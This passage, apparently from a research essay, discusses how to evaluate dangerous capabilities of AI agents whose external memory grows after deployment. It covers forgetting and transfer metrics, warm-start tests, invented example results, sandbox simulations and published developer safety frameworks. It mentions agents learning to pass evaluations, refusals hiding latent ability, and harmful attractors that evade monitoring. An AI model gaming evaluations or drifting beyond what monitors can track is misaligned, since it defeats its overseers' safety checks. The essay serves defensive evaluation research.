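Average accuracy (ACC) doesn't reveal this. It is highest at the end of the stream, when the hazardous score is lower than at any other point since learning began. In a benchmark with 20 task families, a hazardous score could rise from 0.10 to 0.80 and raise the average by only 3.5 points, which small losses elsewhere could cancel. The average is still useful for checking the memory system. If memory doesn't improve the agent's scores on ordinary tasks either, a low hazardous score may only mean that the memory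 works badly.

In this example, forward transfer leaves out the hazardous task because its formula starts with the second task. When the hazardous task comes later, what forward transfer can show depends on the baseline. Against a within-task baseline, it can be negative even while the agent becomes more capable. Hu and colleagues' agent, for example, had a transfer score of −9.5 although memory had raised its success rate from 54 to 71 percent, which would have been enough to cross a threshold of 70 percent. The 2017 version is more helpful here because it can show whether ordinary work brings the agent closer to being able to do the hazardous task, provided the experimenter reports that task separately.

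Backward transfer for the hazardous task is −0.10, meaning the agent now scores lower on it than it did just after task 1. But anyone with a copy of the memory from after task 2 can restore it and have an agent that scores 0.75. This loss lowers the risk only if no copy exists, a better search wouldn't recover the missing notes, and the agent doesn't relearn what it lost. The forgetting measure is more informative than backward transfer because adding it to the current score gives the peak score (0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75). Subtracting backward transfer from the current score gives only the score just after task 1, 0.70.

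A gain in an agent's capability can be dangerous even if it disappears the following week, because an attacker needs the agent to succeed only once. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts a gain as continual learning only if it survives delay and interference, can be revised when the world changes, and transfers beyond the episodes the agent remembers. That standard is sensible for claims about learning, but it is stricter than a safety assessment needs.

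The area under the learning curve measures how quickly an agent learns. Of the agents described earlier with the same area of 0.45, the one that stays flat never reaches a threshold of 0.70, while the one that rises steadily from 0 to 0.90 reaches it 78 percent of the way through the stream. The area therefore can't show whether an agent will become dangerous, but the curve can help evaluators decide how often to retest. If the fastest agent reaches the threshold after 150 tasks and a typical user gives it 50 tasks a day, it will get there in three days, so testing every three months is far too infrequent.

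Gain on the hazardous task is the most relevant of these metrics to dangerous capability, since it is the left side of the inequality above for one memory state. It still needs to be reported with the absolute score, because a gain of 10 points takes an agent from 0.65 to above the threshold but leaves one that starts at 0.30 well below it. Dividing the gain by the margin accounts for this difference in starting scores. In the example, the agent's gain after task 2 was 113 percent of its margin.

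Some of the controls from earlier sections can help explain a gain in dangerous capability, but they don't make a score of 0.75 any less dangerous. An equal-token control, for example, might show that most of the gain came from extra computation rather than the stored content, which would warn a developer that limiting the memory may not help.

Chance also affects the threshold test. If each score in the example came from 100 independent trials, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.67 to 0.83 for the peak and 0.50 to 0.70 for the final state. A researcher would need more trials to claim that the agent had crossed the 0.70 threshold, because the peak's interval includes scores below it. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that the score is below the threshold, and a peak of 0.75 does not show that.

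### Four numbers to report

A developer could publish four more numbers for each hazardous task, along with the cold-start score. This is a proposal, not an established standard:

- The warm-start score, which is the agent's score on the hazardous task after a realistic amount of ordinary use.
- The highest score across all saved memory states, confirmed with fresh runs of the best one.
- The amount of experience that the fastest memory build needed to reach the threshold, or the amount it received without reaching it.
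- The gain from harmless experience alone, measured with streams that contain nothing resembling the hazardous task.

Here is what the results might look like for an agent with a danger threshold of 70 percent. The numbers are invented:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Cold-start score | 30% |
| Warm-start score after 2,000 typical tasks | 44% |
| Highest confirmed score, from 400 fresh trials | 62% (interval 57–67%) |
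| Experience needed to reach the threshold | Not reached in 2,000 tasks, in any of ten builds |
| Gain from harmless experience alone | +6 points |

With memory, the agent's margin below the threshold is 8 points, or as little as 3 at the upper end of the interval. The cold-start score alone would give a margin of 40 points, so memory reduces it by 32. Harmless experience accounts for only a small gain, which suggests that an ordinary user is unlikely to bring the agent near the threshold by accident. If the build that reached 62 percent had practised legal security work, the developer could watch for users who give the agent a lot of such practice instead of restricting everyone's memory.

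*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) already uses parts of this method to examine whether agents behave less safely as harmless memories accumulate. In one stream of emails, violations rose over time, but they also rose for agents without memory, so the trend reflected changes in the emails and wasn't evidence about memory. To control for such changes, the study tested agents on a fixed set of situations, using read-only memory snapshots built from longer and longer parts of the stream. The experiments covered five streams and seven memory designs. They measured unsafe behaviour, but the same procedure would measure capability if proxy tasks replaced the test situations.

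Read-only snapshots also keep an agent from learning to pass the evaluation, a risk the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises for models that learn continually.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which many copies of a system go through long simulated histories in parallel. The evaluators pause learning at regular intervals to test what the system can do and how it tends to behave. They can script the history, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own next task. Letting it choose may be especially important for hazardous tasks, because the system could then seek out the experience it lacks.

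Evaluators must also separate ability from willingness. An agent that refuses a hazardous task scores zero, even if it could do it. If its memory then fills with cases in which users had good reasons for similar requests, it may start to comply, and its higher score would look like a gain in ability. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues more generally that safety measures lose their last-mover advantage when a model learns after deployment. At present, safety training comes after most of what the model learns, but an agent's experience in use comes after safety training. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, current evaluations already include versions of a model without its harmlessness training. Using such a version for both the cold-start and warm-start tests would keep refusals out of the comparison.

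*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that evidence about capability is not evidence about safety, so a warm-start test on proxy tasks can't replace tests of how the agent behaves.

### What these numbers can't rule out

In the invented results, none of the ten builds reached the threshold. If they were a random sample of the memories that real users would produce, the true share that reach it could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level:

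$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 builds with no crossings, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300. For a product with a million users, 1 percent is still 10,000 memory stores. The calculation also assumes the simulated streams resemble real use, which is hard to check before release.

More sampling wouldn't necessarily solve this, and Pacchiardi and colleagues use two ideas from the mathematics of changing systems to explain why. The first is that in a chaotic system, two histories that start almost identically can end up far apart, so a forecast that works in the sandbox may fail in use. The second is that a system can have several attractors, which are states or patterns that it settles into and tends to stay in. If every simulated history starts in conditions that lead to a harmless attractor, none will show that a harmful one exists. This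 could happen in an agent with external memory because stored content affects what the agent retrieves, and so what it does and stores next.

A single bad history shows that a bad outcome is reachable, but no number of good histories can rule it out. Attackers make this worse because they choose the history deliberately. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both obstacles plausible but have not measured them in real agents, and they expect the severity to depend on the system's design. They suggest, among other things, that developers stop agents from accumulating experience beyond the point where predictions are reliable, and that they pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track where the agent is heading.

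That first suggestion fits well with the deployment window. Clymer and colleagues say regulators should reassess a system when its developer wants to extend the window. For an agent with memory, the safety case could define the window by experience as well as by date, because two agents released on the same day can have very different amounts of experience a month later. The window might cover the first 2,000 tasks, after which the developer would have to test again or clear the memory.

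Under-elicitation is the other large gap. The results apply only to the memory designs that the evaluators tried, and a user might have a better one. A partial answer is to adapt a requirement that Clymer and colleagues set for weights, that developers fine-tune the system on human demonstrations. Experts could write the most helpful notes they can for the proxy tasks and put them straight into the agent's memory. If the agent still failed by a wide margin, its own notes would probably not be enough either. However, experts may not know which notes would help a particular model, and an attacker might have material that evaluators lack. The cyber template makes a similar point about fine-tuning, giving the example of a government that owns an unpublished database of software weaknesses.

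Proxy tasks are least reliable when the danger comes from particular facts. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities from factual knowledge, such as a memorised key to an online service, and from an agent's tools and permissions. If an agent has maintained one company's network for six months, its memory may include where the backups are and which password never changes. It could then be able to attack that company while scoring no better than a new agent on generic capture-the-flag challenges. Conversely, an agent with the solutions to old challenges in its memory could pass the proxy tasks without being much use against a real target.

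### What developers and institutes have published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes its evaluations as pre-deployment, but they may still have started with a filled memory store. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Such a comparison accounts for later learning only if the new model gains no more from memory than the old one.

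The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has a section on the scope, timing and external review of Risk Reports. A warm-start score would fit naturally into such a report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and OpenAI applied it in its announcement about Astra. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, simulated use correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of challenging prompts. This method estimates how often a model misbehaves, so it doesn't measure the limits of the model's capabilities. But simulations that began with memory stores of different ages could show how the risk changes as an agent gains experience.

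*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google DeepMind staff with the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that testing a model before release becomes less effective as more of its ability comes from what people build around it. The paper uses "continual learning" mainly for changes to a model's weights and lists it as a future concern. External memory fits better in its category of systems gain, which includes tools, context engineering and software that coordinates several agents. The paper's example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave an LLM a code browser and a debugger and became the first LLM agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

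They also say that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than looking for the absolute limit of its ability. An evaluator could apply this to memory by asking what an agent could do after three months of practice on a $10,000 budget. However, a position paper isn't company policy, and it doesn't show how Google DeepMind tests its own models.

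Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, helped write the 2024 cyber template. It requires developers to monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case if new risks appear, and have a procedure for taking the system offline quickly. It also directs evaluators to public leaderboards, to keep track of new ways of improving agents, and to METR's guidelines on eliciting capabilities. METR is an organisation that evaluates frontier models. These recommendations for a safety case are not evidence of how either organisation tests agents with accumulated memory.

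Public documentation gives outsiders little basis for deciding whether developers test hazardous tasks after an agent has accumulated months of experience, though this lack of evidence doesn't prove that they don't. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough to connect a safety evaluation fully to the system that people use, whose prompts, filters and settings may differ from those in the evaluation.

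### Whether a margin is enough for now

Someone could reasonably accept all this and still think that cold-start tests with a good margin are adequate today, because the measured gains from memory are often small. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the method that did best during the stream gained almost nothing, on average, on held-out problems. In *Continual Learning Bench*, systems built to manage memory did no better overall than keeping past interactions in the prompt. If a model is 50 points below the threshold and memory typically adds between 0 and 20, the cold-start test seems enough.

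Fine-tuning strengthens that case. A developer who follows Clymer and colleagues has already trained the model on demonstrations of the proxy tasks, which for many tasks should help it at least as much as its own notes would. If the model still fails by a wide margin, ordinary memory is unlikely to make up the difference. Goemans and colleagues also accept in their position paper that the base model remains important. Many of the best-known demonstrations of what added software can do, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

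The inequality requires the largest gain, and the published gains are a poor guide to it because they are mostly averages over many tasks and over whatever task orders the experimenters used. The weak results of the dedicated systems in *Continual Learning Bench* could mean that memory helps little. They could equally mean that the systems were badly designed, in which case a better design could raise the gains without any change to the model. Many of the experiments also used small or old models.

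Newer models could make the gains larger or smaller. In the research projects described earlier, the strongest models improved least. Goemans and colleagues observe the same pattern with basic tools, but add that complex systems can produce increasing returns when the underlying model is very capable. They also consider gains from systems harder to extrapolate than gains from extra computation, so forecasting can't yet replace measurement.

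Some gains on harmless tasks have already been larger than a typical margin. In *LifelongAgentBench*, past trajectories raised a small model's score on database tasks by 59 points, and in *EmbodiedCLBench*, two practice tasks raised one agent's success rate on harder tasks by 41 points. A developer therefore can't justify a 40-point margin by claiming that memory never adds more than that, though neither result shows that memory would help as much with a cyberattack.

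A cold-start test with a margin is therefore most convincing when the model also does badly on the components of the hazardous task and fine-tuning doesn't help much. It is least convincing when the model can already do most of the steps and fails because it lacks local knowledge or makes avoidable mistakes, which a few pages of notes can fix. For such a model, even one warm-start test with expert-written notes would be more informative than further cold-start tests, and it would take far less work than filling a performance matrix.
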